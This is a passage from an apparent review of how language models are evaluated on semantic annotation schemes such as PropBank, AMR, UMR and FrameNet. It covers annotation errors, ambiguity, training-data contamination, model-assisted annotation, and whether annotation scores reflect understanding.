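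Inconsistencies, where annotators label similar cases differently, are harder to find than plain errors. *Annotation Error Detection* (2022) compared automatic methods for finding both in CoNLL-03. Inconsistencies made up about three quarters of the cases in the hardest group, and the methods almost never found them. AMR is at more risk of inconsistency than the original PropBank, in which two people labelled every verb.

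Sometimes the expert annotation is only one of several defensible answers. The first line in the AMR collection for *The Little Prince* is "Chapter 7", and the gold graph links the number to the chapter with a general modifier relation. When *AMR Normalization for Fairer Evaluation* tested three parsers on this line, each chose a different relation. Smatch penalises this twice, for a missing relation and for an extra one, so a parser would score higher by leaving the number out. For "five apples", leaving out the five scores 0.80, while including it under the wrong relation scores 0.67.

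### Sentences with more than one right answer

In "John saw the man with a telescope", either John or the man may have the telescope. Mansouri uses this sentence to show that an AMR graph generally records only one reading. If the graph is simplified to one node each for John, the man, the telescope and the seeing, each reading has seven triples, and the two readings differ only in whether the telescope attaches to the seeing or to the man. A parser that produces the unrecorded reading therefore scores (2 × 6) / (7 + 7) = 0.86, but it scores zero in a diagnostic category that checks only the attachment.

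Annotators can disagree because the sentence itself is ambiguous. *We're Afraid Language Models Aren't Modeling Ambiguity* (2023) tested this with inference questions built around ambiguous sentences. Annotators who had to give a single answer hardly agreed, with a kappa of 0.12. Rewording each sentence to have only one reading raised kappa to 0.67. When asked about specific readings, annotators accepted 96.7% of the genuine ones as plausible, compared with 46.7% of the false ones included as a check. The researchers chose these items for their ambiguity, so the result doesn't show how much of the disagreement in PropBank or AMR has the same cause.

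An answer key could list every valid reading and accept a match with any of them, but this would take more annotation. FrameNet's annotators also have to choose between valid readings when they label the kind of situation a phrase describes. In a sentence about children who "started going to school", the school can be the children's destination or the activity they began. *Evaluating the Impact of LLM-Assisted Annotation in a Perspectivized Setting* (Belcavello, Matos and colleagues, 2025) treats both interpretations as legitimate and does not score annotations against a single correct answer.

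### Whether models have seen the answers

The answer key may have been in a model's training data, because much of it is public. The PropBank annotations are on GitHub, and the university that maintains PropBank has posted the frame files and the manual, *English PropBank Annotation Guidelines* (Bonial, Bonn and colleagues, 2015). Anyone can download part of the AMR collection, including *The Little Prince*, and the Linguistic Data Consortium distributes the rest.

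Models have evidently seen some AMR. Without any examples, GPT-4 wrote something that looked like an AMR graph for all 30 sentences in Ettinger and colleagues' test. Sun, Xue and colleagues (2024), in *Chinese UMR annotation*, asked a later version of GPT-4 for graphs in Uniform Meaning Representation (UMR), an extension of AMR whose first release came after the model's training. It produced no well-formed graphs without examples. Models can know the format without having memorised the graphs, and Ettinger and colleagues found no sign of memorisation when they compared old sentences with ones published in 2023.

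When a model's developers publish its training data, researchers can check whether it contains the test items. Spaulding and colleagues included two such model families, OLMo and Pythia, and confirmed that their training data did not. When inapplicable items were left out, OLMo 2, with 7 billion parameters, judged proto-role properties about as well as GPT-4o, scoring 81.9 against 81.1 on the newspaper collection and 79.6 against 79.2 on the web collection. A model can therefore reach GPT-4o's level on this task without having seen the answers. This doesn't rule out memorisation in GPT-4o, which did better than OLMo 2 when inapplicable items counted as "no". Nobody seems to have tested a commercial model by giving it the first half of a gold graph and checking whether it can reproduce the rest from memory.

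For closed models, the alternative is to use new items. Bonn and colleagues labelled 35 new sentences themselves, but they describe the set as too small for a full diagnostic benchmark. Sun and colleagues chose two news articles from the second half of 2023 to try to avoid GPT-4's training data. This protection is temporary, because later models may have been trained on both the articles and any published annotations.

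Generated items are easier to replace than annotated ones. The grammars behind part of GrAPES generate each sentence together with its graph, so researchers can produce new sentences if they suspect that the old ones have leaked. This avoids annotator mistakes, but the grammar can contain errors, and the sentences are less varied than real text.

### What the schemes leave out

A correct answer key can still miss part of a sentence's meaning. AMR leaves out tense, articles, the difference between singular and plural, and the scope of words like *every*. It also doesn't distinguish real events from imagined ones. The graph for "The boy wants to go" gives the wanting and the going the same status, though the boy may never go. A model that misunderstood any of this would lose no points. These gaps also affect tests built from AMR, such as Sentence Smith, because a program that turns a graph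 back into English has to guess the tense.

AMR's analyses also depend on which words PropBank covers. AMR represents a history teacher as a person who teaches history, with a node for the teaching, but it uses a plain "professor" node for a history professor because PropBank's entry for *profess* doesn't fit. "He was absent" and "He was not present" have different graphs, although AMR aims to give sentences with the same meaning the same graph.

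PropBank also has gaps. For *Controlled Crowdsourcing for High-Quality QA-SRL Annotation* (2019), trained crowd workers wrote questions and answers about the participants in each event. On 200 *Wall Street Journal* sentences, they found most of the roles in PropBank, as well as arguments that PropBank lacks. Some of these additions may be mistakes, but a model is penalized for naming a real participant that PropBank omits.

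PropBank and AMR are mostly in English, and Banarescu and colleagues describe AMR as heavily biased towards English. The first PropBank contains only financial news. AMR 3.0 is broader, but Yuen and colleagues argue that its news and web text contains few of the complex constructions on which parsers fail. A good average score on such text is weak evidence of how well a model handles rarer constructions or other kinds of writing.

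UMR fills some of these gaps. It keeps AMR's participants and word senses and adds:

- aspect, such as whether an event is a state, a habit or a completed action
- person, number and quantification
- how certain the writer, or someone the writer cites, is that an event happened
- the order of events in time
- links between mentions of the same person, thing or event across sentences

Sun and colleagues give the example of two Chinese sentences about a company that planned to sell a television station in order to develop another. The UMR annotation places the planning before the sale and the sale before the development. It also marks the buyer's planning, described in the second sentence, as overlapping with the seller's.

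UMR's extra detail makes a reliable key harder to produce. In its first release, each language had fewer than a thousand annotated sentences. Sun and colleagues' annotators, who were still in training, had Smatch agreement of 0.61 and 0.53 on two articles, although they worked only on the sentence-level part of UMR.

### When a model helps to write the key

Because annotation is slow, researchers have begun asking people to correct a model's first draft. Sun and colleagues had four annotators work on two Chinese articles of 26 sentences each. Each annotator wrote UMR graphs for one article from scratch and corrected GPT-4's drafts for the other. Writing the graphs from scratch took about seven to nine hours per article, and correcting the drafts took about three.

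The drafts were rough, scoring between 0.53 and 0.56 against the consensus graphs on the first article. Sun and colleagues consider this not far below the 0.61 agreement between annotators. However, the two annotators scored 0.80 and 0.75 against the same consensus, although they had an advantage because they wrote it. They reported that GPT-4 handled short sentences well but often got the relations between clauses wrong in long ones. Sun and colleagues measured the time saved but not the quality of the corrected graphs.

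The FrameNet study by Belcavello and colleagues used 311 sentences from Brazilian television news. Five annotators labelled some from scratch and corrected a parser's labels on others, so that every document had both kinds of annotation. The parser, LOME, is a specialised program built on a multilingual language model, not a chatbot. The table gives averages per document, except for time.

| | People alone | Parser alone | People correcting the parser |
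|---|---|---|---|
| Words with an annotated frame | 129 | 126 | 160 |
| Different frames used | 68 | 53 | 81 |
| Required roles recorded | 96% | 34% | 91% |
| Minutes per sentence | 15.0 | not reported | 13.0 |

People who corrected the parser's output annotated more words and used a wider range of frames than people who worked without it. They saved only two minutes per sentence on average, and on seven of the 12 documents they saved no time. They accepted only 7% of the parser's annotations unchanged, edited 65% and deleted 20%. The parser scores low on required roles mainly because it labels only phrases present in the sentence, while people also record participants that the sentence implies.

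The corrected annotations were slightly more similar to the parser's output (0.78, where 1 means identical) than to annotations people made from scratch (0.75), so the parser's suggestions may have steered the annotators. But different people annotated each document in the two conditions, and nobody measured how similar two people's from-scratch annotations would be. The fall in required roles from 96% to 91% may be another sign of influence, though Belcavello and colleagues consider it minor.

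An answer key that retains a language model's suggestions will favour that model and similar ones when researchers use it as a test. PropBank's annotation also started from automatic labels, but a rule-based program produced them and two people checked them independently. The same procedure would catch a language model's mistake if only one annotator accepted it, but would miss a plausible mistake that both accepted.

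## Whether failing to annotate means failing to understand

When GPT-4 writes a bad AMR graph, it may have misread the sentence, or it may have understood it but not known how AMR represents it. This is a problem of construct validity, which is whether a test measures the ability it claims to measure. Annotation tests are meant to measure how well a model analyses meaning, but passing them also requires knowing the scheme's conventions.

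### The case that the errors are real

GPT-4 seems to lack more than knowledge of the annotation conventions. If that were all it lacked, its errors should have little to do with how a sentence is built, but in the PropBank test by Bonn and colleagues it did far better on sentences with objects than on those without. Ettinger and colleagues also found that it made similar mistakes in its AMR graphs and its plain-English analyses.

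Some evidence of weak understanding comes from tests that involve no annotation. Dentella, Günther and colleagues (2023), in *Testing AI on language comprehension tasks reveals insensitivity to underlying meaning*, wrote 40 yes-or-no questions about short texts. For example, after the text "John deceived Mary and Lucy was deceived by Mary", the question is whether Mary deceived Lucy. The texts use common verbs and proper names, with no pronouns or negation. They chose the question format because critics of earlier work had objected that judging grammaticality is a special skill that models may lack.

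The study put each question to seven models three times in each of two settings. In one, replies could be any length, and in the other, the models were told to answer in one word. It also tested 400 people. GPT-4 was the best model at 83%, Falcon and Llama 2 scored 66%, and the other four did no better than guessing. The fitted statistics imply that a typical person answers a typical question correctly about 95% of the time in either setting, while a typical model does so 44% of the time with free-length replies and 69% with one-word replies.

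A person would be unlikely to make some of these errors. When a prompt stated that John read to himself, Anthony and Franck, Google's Gemini answered that it was impossible to say for sure whether Franck was read to, partly because what John was reading was unknown. Dentella and colleagues conclude that the models lack a real understanding of language, and suggest that the models have no mechanism for combining grammar and meaning.

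The result has two weaknesses. The expected answer to half of the questions is "no", which is right only if the text mentions everything that happened. "Steve hugged Molly and Donna was kissed by Molly" does not rule out that someone also kissed Molly. People readily make this assumption, but a model that doesn't may still have understood who did what. The models are also old, since the team tested them between December 2023 and February 2024. In 2026, GPT-5 correctly answered 99% of FrameBench's plain-English questions about verb meanings, although those questions do not test roles directly.

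### The case that annotation is a separate skill

Most people who understand "the chair broke under you" could not say that the chair is ARG1 of break.01. Schneider and Anastasopoulos (2026) note in *Speaking of Language*, an overview of research on metalanguage (language about language), that five-year-olds can form regular plurals but have no concept of a noun. The knowledge people use to communicate is mostly implicit, and linguistics makes it explicit. Schneider and Anastasopoulos therefore classify parsing as a metalinguistic task.

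Under their definition, an instruction is metalinguistic if it refers to communication or to the linguistic nature of the input or output. The plain-English prompts by Ettinger and colleagues were therefore still metalinguistic, because they asked for a sentence's main event and its arguments. Asking "What is the capital of France?" or whether Mary deceived Lucy is not metalinguistic.

Lupyan (2025) argues in *Large language models have learned to use language*, a commentary published in December, that annotation tasks are the wrong test and that "what counts is use". The commentary responds to linguists who took ChatGPT's failure to draw a tree for a nested sentence as evidence that it lacks basic principles of linguistic structure. Lupyan calls this argument absurd, since a 5-year-old can use language very well but cannot draw a parse tree.

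The comparison with a child has limits. A large model has probably read many linguistics texts, so unfamiliarity with linguistics explains its failures less well than it explains a 5-year-old's. People can also learn to annotate quickly, as PropBank's annotators did in about three days. "Use" is also a loose standard. Lupyan cites models passing the Turing test, in which people try to tell a machine from a human in conversation, but a conversation can go well even if one speaker sometimes mixes up who did what. Dentella and colleagues similarly compare a model to a painter who can reproduce a face from pictures without knowing the person.

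### When a model's answers and its probabilities disagree

Experiments can show whether a model has knowledge that its answers don't reflect. In *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, Hu and Levy (2023) measured the same knowledge in two ways. One was to read directly the probability that a model gives to a word. After "The archer released the", a model that has learned what archers do should give *arrow* a higher probability than *interview*. The other was to ask the model in a prompt which of the two words is more likely to come next.

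"Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models" (Hu and Levy, 2023) compares prompting a model with a question to directly measuring the probabilities it assigns to text. It tests both methods on word prediction, the plausibility of events and grammar, using six models from Google and OpenAI, up to GPT-3.5. Direct measurement nearly always did as well as prompting or better, and the two methods agreed less as the prompted task moved further from predicting the next word. A failed prompt is therefore not conclusive evidence that a model lacks the knowledge being tested.

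Linguists distinguish competence, what a speaker knows, from performance, what the speaker does on a given occasion. The linguist Roni Katzir has argued that a language model's failures reflect its competence because, unlike a tired person, it cannot recover from a mistake with more time. Hu and Levy suggest instead that a model's probabilities correspond to competence and its answers to performance.

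Their evidence is limited. They gave no examples in the prompts, and they tested no chat models because OpenAI did not release those models' probabilities. Some of the larger models did relatively well when prompted with the plausibility questions, so the gap may be smaller for stronger models.

Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, imagine a model that has never seen the word *grammatical*. It could know as much grammar as any other model, yet it could not say whether a sentence was grammatical. Similarly, a model that had never seen the label ARG1 could not apply it, even if it understood the role the label describes.

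The probability a model gives a sentence depends on what the sentence says as well as on its grammar, so it is also an imperfect measure of grammatical knowledge. Hu and colleagues point out that a model may reasonably give the ungrammatical "He went to the store herself" a higher probability than "Cordelia went to the store herself", because sentences about an unnamed man are much more common than sentences about someone called Cordelia. A fair comparison needs two sentences with nearly the same message.

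Semantic roles are hard to test by comparing the probabilities of two sentences, because swapping the roles changes the message. The probabilities of "The dog bit the child" and "The child bit the dog" mostly reflect which event is more common. Oba and Sugawara's test avoids this problem by comparing two statements about the same sentence.

### Models that can analyse sentences

Language models can analyze sentences explicitly. In *Large linguistic models* (2023, updated in 2025 with newer models), Beguš, Dabkowski and Rhodes gave four models 30 new sentences for each of three syntax tasks. For example, the models had to draw trees for both meanings of "Eliza wanted her cast out", which could mean that Eliza wanted to be rid of a plaster cast or that she wanted someone to throw a woman out. Three graduate students in linguistics graded the answers by majority vote.

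| Task | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Llama 3.1, 405 billion parameters | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trees for both readings of an ambiguous sentence | 0.33 or less | 0.33 or less | 0.33 or less | 0.63 |
| Trees for phrases nested inside similar phrases | about 0.36 | about 0.36 | about 0.36 | 0.87 |
| Trees showing where a moved word came from | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.93 |

OpenAI's o1, from 2024, reasons at length before it answers, which Beguš and colleagues suspect explains its lead. It also led on a test of sound patterns in invented languages, correctly stating the conditions for a pattern in 63% of cases, compared with less than 14% for the other models. Memorisation is unlikely to explain these results because the researchers wrote all the items themselves.

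If a model can apply one formal scheme to new sentences, its failure on another is harder to blame on a general inability to describe language, though it could still come from not knowing that scheme. Beguš and colleagues did not test semantic roles or AMR. They chose a type of tree that is prominent in the linguistics literature and so probably common in training data, whereas AMR graphs are rare. They told the graders to ignore mistakes unrelated to the skill in question, which is more lenient than Smatch scoring.

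### The same content in two formats

A model that has misread a sentence should do badly in any format, but one that just doesn't know the notation should do better when the format changes. Chaturvedi and Asher (2024), in *Learning Semantic Structure through First-Order-Logic Translation*, compared two formats using sentences such as "there was a red car in front of a blue house", where models had to track which object had which property.

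In one format, the models answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether the car was red. A model got credit for a sentence only if it correctly answered every question about it, four for the simplest sentences and twelve for the hardest. In the other format, the models translated the sentence into a logical formula, and a program checked whether the formula attached the right properties to the right objects. The table gives the percentage of sentences that each of three models got completely right.

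| Properties per object | Format | Mistral, 7 billion parameters | Llama 2, 13 billion | Llama 3, 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | questions | 59.0 | 62.6 | 56.5 |
| One | formula | 85.7 | 92.3 | 90.5 |
| Two | questions | 51.7 | 54.6 | 35.0 |
| Two | formula | 22.3 | 44.6 | 70.0 |
| Three | questions | 48.5 | 49.6 | 20.8 |
| Three | formula | 20.5 | 45.1 | 29.1 |

All three models did better on formulas than on questions when each object had one property. With two properties, Mistral did much better on questions and Llama 3 on formulas, so testing with only one format would have underestimated one of those two models.

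The wording of the question also mattered. With two properties per object, Llama 2 got 81.5% of sentences completely right when asked questions like "Was the car red?" but 27.7% when asked questions like "Was there a red car?", although the two mean the same thing for these sentences. The higher figure suggests that Llama 2 could usually recover the content. But a reader who knows that the car is red also knows that there is a red car, so the inconsistency is itself a failure of understanding. Chaturvedi and Asher treat it as a reason to doubt both the question format and the model's grasp of what the questions mean.

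The formulas also help separate errors of notation from errors of content. Only 48% of Mistral's formulas for the simplest sentences were identical to the gold formulas, but 86% had the right content. Much of the difference arose because the models often merged several properties into one predicate, such as BigRedShiny, where the gold formula has three. The models also made errors of content by dropping properties or inventing them. One formula for a dirty white table included the predicate DontMindIfImWhite. Yes-or-no questions would not reveal such additions, because nobody would think to ask about them.

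Chaturvedi and Asher prompted the models to answer the questions but fine-tuned them to write formulas, so their comparison doesn't isolate the effect of format. FrameBench's comparison of plain-English questions with frame names has a similar problem, because the two tasks used different sentences.

### Errors that belong to the scheme

Unfamiliar conventions should also cause errors mainly in the parts of a scheme that a reader could not guess. As this predicts, GPT-4o did much worse on AMR-specific categories than it did overall in Li and Fowlie's test, while AMRBart did nearly as well on them. But GPT-4o also did badly on sentences like "I fell", so conventions may not explain everything.

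GPT-4's mistakes with subjects in the PropBank test could come from misunderstanding either the label or the sentence. If GPT-4 thought that ARG0 meant "subject", it would label the chair in "the chair broke" as ARG0 even if it knew that the chair was the thing broken. But GPT-4 still mislabelled most such sentences when the prompt gave it the correct roleset, which lists the verb's roles, so a misunderstanding of the label is less likely.

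### What a little instruction does

A person who understands a sentence but does not know the notation should improve quickly once someone explains it. Prompted models do improve, but unevenly. Giving GPT-3.5 five examples more than tripled its Smatch score, but it still scored far below the fine-tuned parsers. Adding the correct roleset to the prompt improved GPT-4's labeling of PropBank roles but made GPT-3.5's worse.

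*LINGGYM* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tests models on 19,612 example sentences from published grammars of 18 languages that have little text online. Each sentence has a word removed, and the model chooses the missing word from four options. Some prompts contain only the sentence, and others add word-by-word glosses, the grammar's explanation of the relevant rule or an English translation. All the models tested did better with the extra information.

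Models can therefore use linguistic descriptions given in a prompt. But choosing among four words is much easier than writing a graph, and an English translation can reveal the missing word's meaning. Schneider and Anastasopoulos also cite studies that cast doubt on whether models learn from the explanations in a grammar book.

General training may also help. Lupyan reports that base models, which have only learned to predict text, assign sensible probabilities to grammatical and ungrammatical sentences but cannot judge them when asked. In preliminary tests, models seemed to learn to separate grammar from meaning explicitly after fine-tuning on a small, general set of instructions that contained no grammar judgments. If this holds up, the fine-tuning taught them to report something they already knew.

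A fair test of AMR would give a model what a trainee annotator gets, including the full guidelines, the frame files, practice sentences and corrections. If the model still mixed up who bit whom, it would be hard to blame the error on unfamiliarity with the scheme alone.

### High scores from small models

A high score may not show understanding. The best AMR scores come from small specialised parsers, and a fine-tuned T5-Base wrote more correct logical formulas than GPT-5, though few people would conclude that it understands English better.

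Chaturvedi and Asher's results for BERT and RoBERTa, two older models, show how training can produce a high score without a general ability. Both models had already learned question answering from an ordinary dataset. The researchers then trained them further on a few sentence patterns about windows and doors, and tested them on other sentences. The table gives the percentage of yes-or-no questions each model answered correctly, where guessing would score 50%.

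| Model | One property each, before | One property each, after | Three properties each, before | Three properties each, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 72.2 | 99.8 | 69.4 | 50.0 |
| RoBERTa-large | 84.6 | 99.0 | 88.2 | 50.0 |

After the extra training, both models were almost perfect on the simple sentences but no better than guessing on the harder ones, where RoBERTa-large had previously scored 88%. A researcher who ran only the simple test would have concluded that the training had taught the models to track properties.

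AMR parsers are less brittle than this because they learn from tens of thousands of varied sentences. They still perform worse on unfamiliar material, as AMRBart did on words and names missing from its training data.

High scores show that an AMR parser can analyze, to some extent, who did what, since it could not otherwise find most of the participants in new sentences. But the parser produces only a graph, and understanding a sentence also includes answering questions about it, drawing conclusions from it and noticing when another sentence contradicts it. An AMR score does not measure any of these abilities.

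### Whether the scores predict other abilities

Annotation scores would matter more if they predicted how well a model does other things. Beguš and colleagues propose linguistic analysis as a measure of general ability. The newest reasoning model did best in their tests, but this is weak support because they tested only four models.

AMR scores are a poor guide to general ability when the comparison includes fine-tuned models. After training on AMR, even a Llama model with 3 billion parameters beat GPT-4o. Among models that work from a prompt alone, the ranking fits general ability better, with GPT-4o ahead of GPT-3.5, but the published scores cover too few models to calculate a useful correlation.

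Raut, Zhu and Pacheco (2025), in *Can LLMs Interpret and Leverage Structured Linguistic Representations?*, tested how well three small models could turn AMR graphs back into English, then gave them other language tasks. With examples in the prompt, Llama 3.1 was the best at reading AMR and Phi-3 the worst. Yet Phi-3 was clearly the best at judging whether one sentence follows from another, and Mistral was slightly ahead at summarising dialogues. Skill at reading AMR did not predict either result, though three models are too few to establish a general pattern.

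### Giving models the graph

Another way to judge whether annotation matters is to give a model the finished graph along with the sentence. If the model has trouble working out who did what, the graph should help it with tasks that depend on this. Earlier models such as BERT and T5 did benefit from AMR in tasks like question answering and summarisation.

Jin, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing the Role of Semantic Representations*, gave GPT-4 AMR graphs produced by a parser and told it in the prompt that it could refer to them. They tested it on five tasks, each scored separately out of 100.

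| Task | Score without AMR | Change with AMR | Items that improved | Items that got worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting paraphrases | 78.25 | −3.04 | 16.5% | 20.2% |
| Translation | 27.52 | −0.83 | 16.5% | 21.2% |
| Identifying logical fallacies | 55.61 | −0.49 | 2.0% | 2.5% |
| Extracting events from medical text | 39.65 | −3.87 | 4.8% | 11.7% |
| Turning questions into database queries | 43.78 | +0.61 | 4.9% | 4.3% |

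The AMR graphs hurt slightly more often than they helped, except on database queries. They changed over a third of the results on paraphrases and translation, and Jin and colleagues found it hard to predict which items would benefit. Some of the harm comes from AMR itself. The graph for "Her swan song disappointed her fans" represents "swan song" as a song modified by a swan, so it looks more like the graph for a bird song than the graph for a final performance.

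Raut and colleagues got mixed results with smaller models. Adding graphs lowered Llama 3.1's score on questions about short passages from 59% to 52%. When the prompt contained no examples, adding graphs raised the similarity between the model's dialogue summaries and human ones from 66% to 76%. With examples in the prompt, the gain was too small to distinguish from chance, and the other two models did not benefit. The similarity score comes from an embedding model, and such models can miss a swap of roles, so a higher score does not show that the summaries reported who did what more accurately.

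A prompted model might fail to benefit from AMR only because it cannot read AMR well, which training could fix. A 2025 study by Zhang and colleagues reported large gains from fine-tuning Llama 3.1 on texts with AMR graphs added. Nguyen, Staiano and Sullivan (2026), in *On the (In)effectiveness of AMR Augmentation for Large Language Models*, could not reproduce those gains when they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 and Qwen3, both with 8 billion parameters, on nine of the same tasks. Two of their 36 comparisons between training with and without AMR showed a significant difference, about as many as chance alone would produce. One favoured AMR and the other favoured training without it.

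The disagreement comes mostly from the models trained without AMR. On the Stanford inference corpus, Zhang and colleagues reported a score of 35.5 for Llama 3.1 trained on plain text. Nguyen and colleagues got 90.9 with the same model, and even BERT reaches about 91%. The graphs could add little to Nguyen and colleagues' model because it already did well without them.

They also tried four harder tasks with longer texts, such as summarising news articles, and again found no consistent benefit. Teaching the models to turn AMR into English first, so that they could read the notation, did not help either.

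To find out why, Nguyen and colleagues tested whether AMR adds information that a model has not already extracted from the sentence. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 describe the relations in the graphs of 178 sentences in plain English. They then measured the perplexity of each description, which is lower when a model predicts the text better. The models received either the sentence alone, the sentence with its graph, or the sentence with a list of the graph's concepts but not their relations.

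| Model | Sentence only | Sentence and graph | Sentence and list of concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 4.42 | 3.64 | 3.72 |
| Llama 3.1, fine-tuned on paraphrases | 3.58 | 3.06 | 3.16 |
| Qwen3 | 19.11 | 14.91 | 14.34 |
| Qwen3, fine-tuned on paraphrases | 5.10 | 4.47 | 4.55 |

The graph made the descriptions easier to predict, but the list of concepts alone helped almost as much. Nguyen and colleagues tested eight model versions, and the full graph did better than the list in six, by only 1% to 3%. They conclude that models can already get the relations from the text.

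This is some evidence that small models know more about who did what than their annotation scores suggest (Llama 3.1 got roughly 50% on PropBank roles). But perplexity averages over every word of a description, and most of those words would be the same if the roles were reversed. A stricter test would compare the correct description with one that swaps the participants, such as "the child bit the dog" for a sentence where the dog bit the child.
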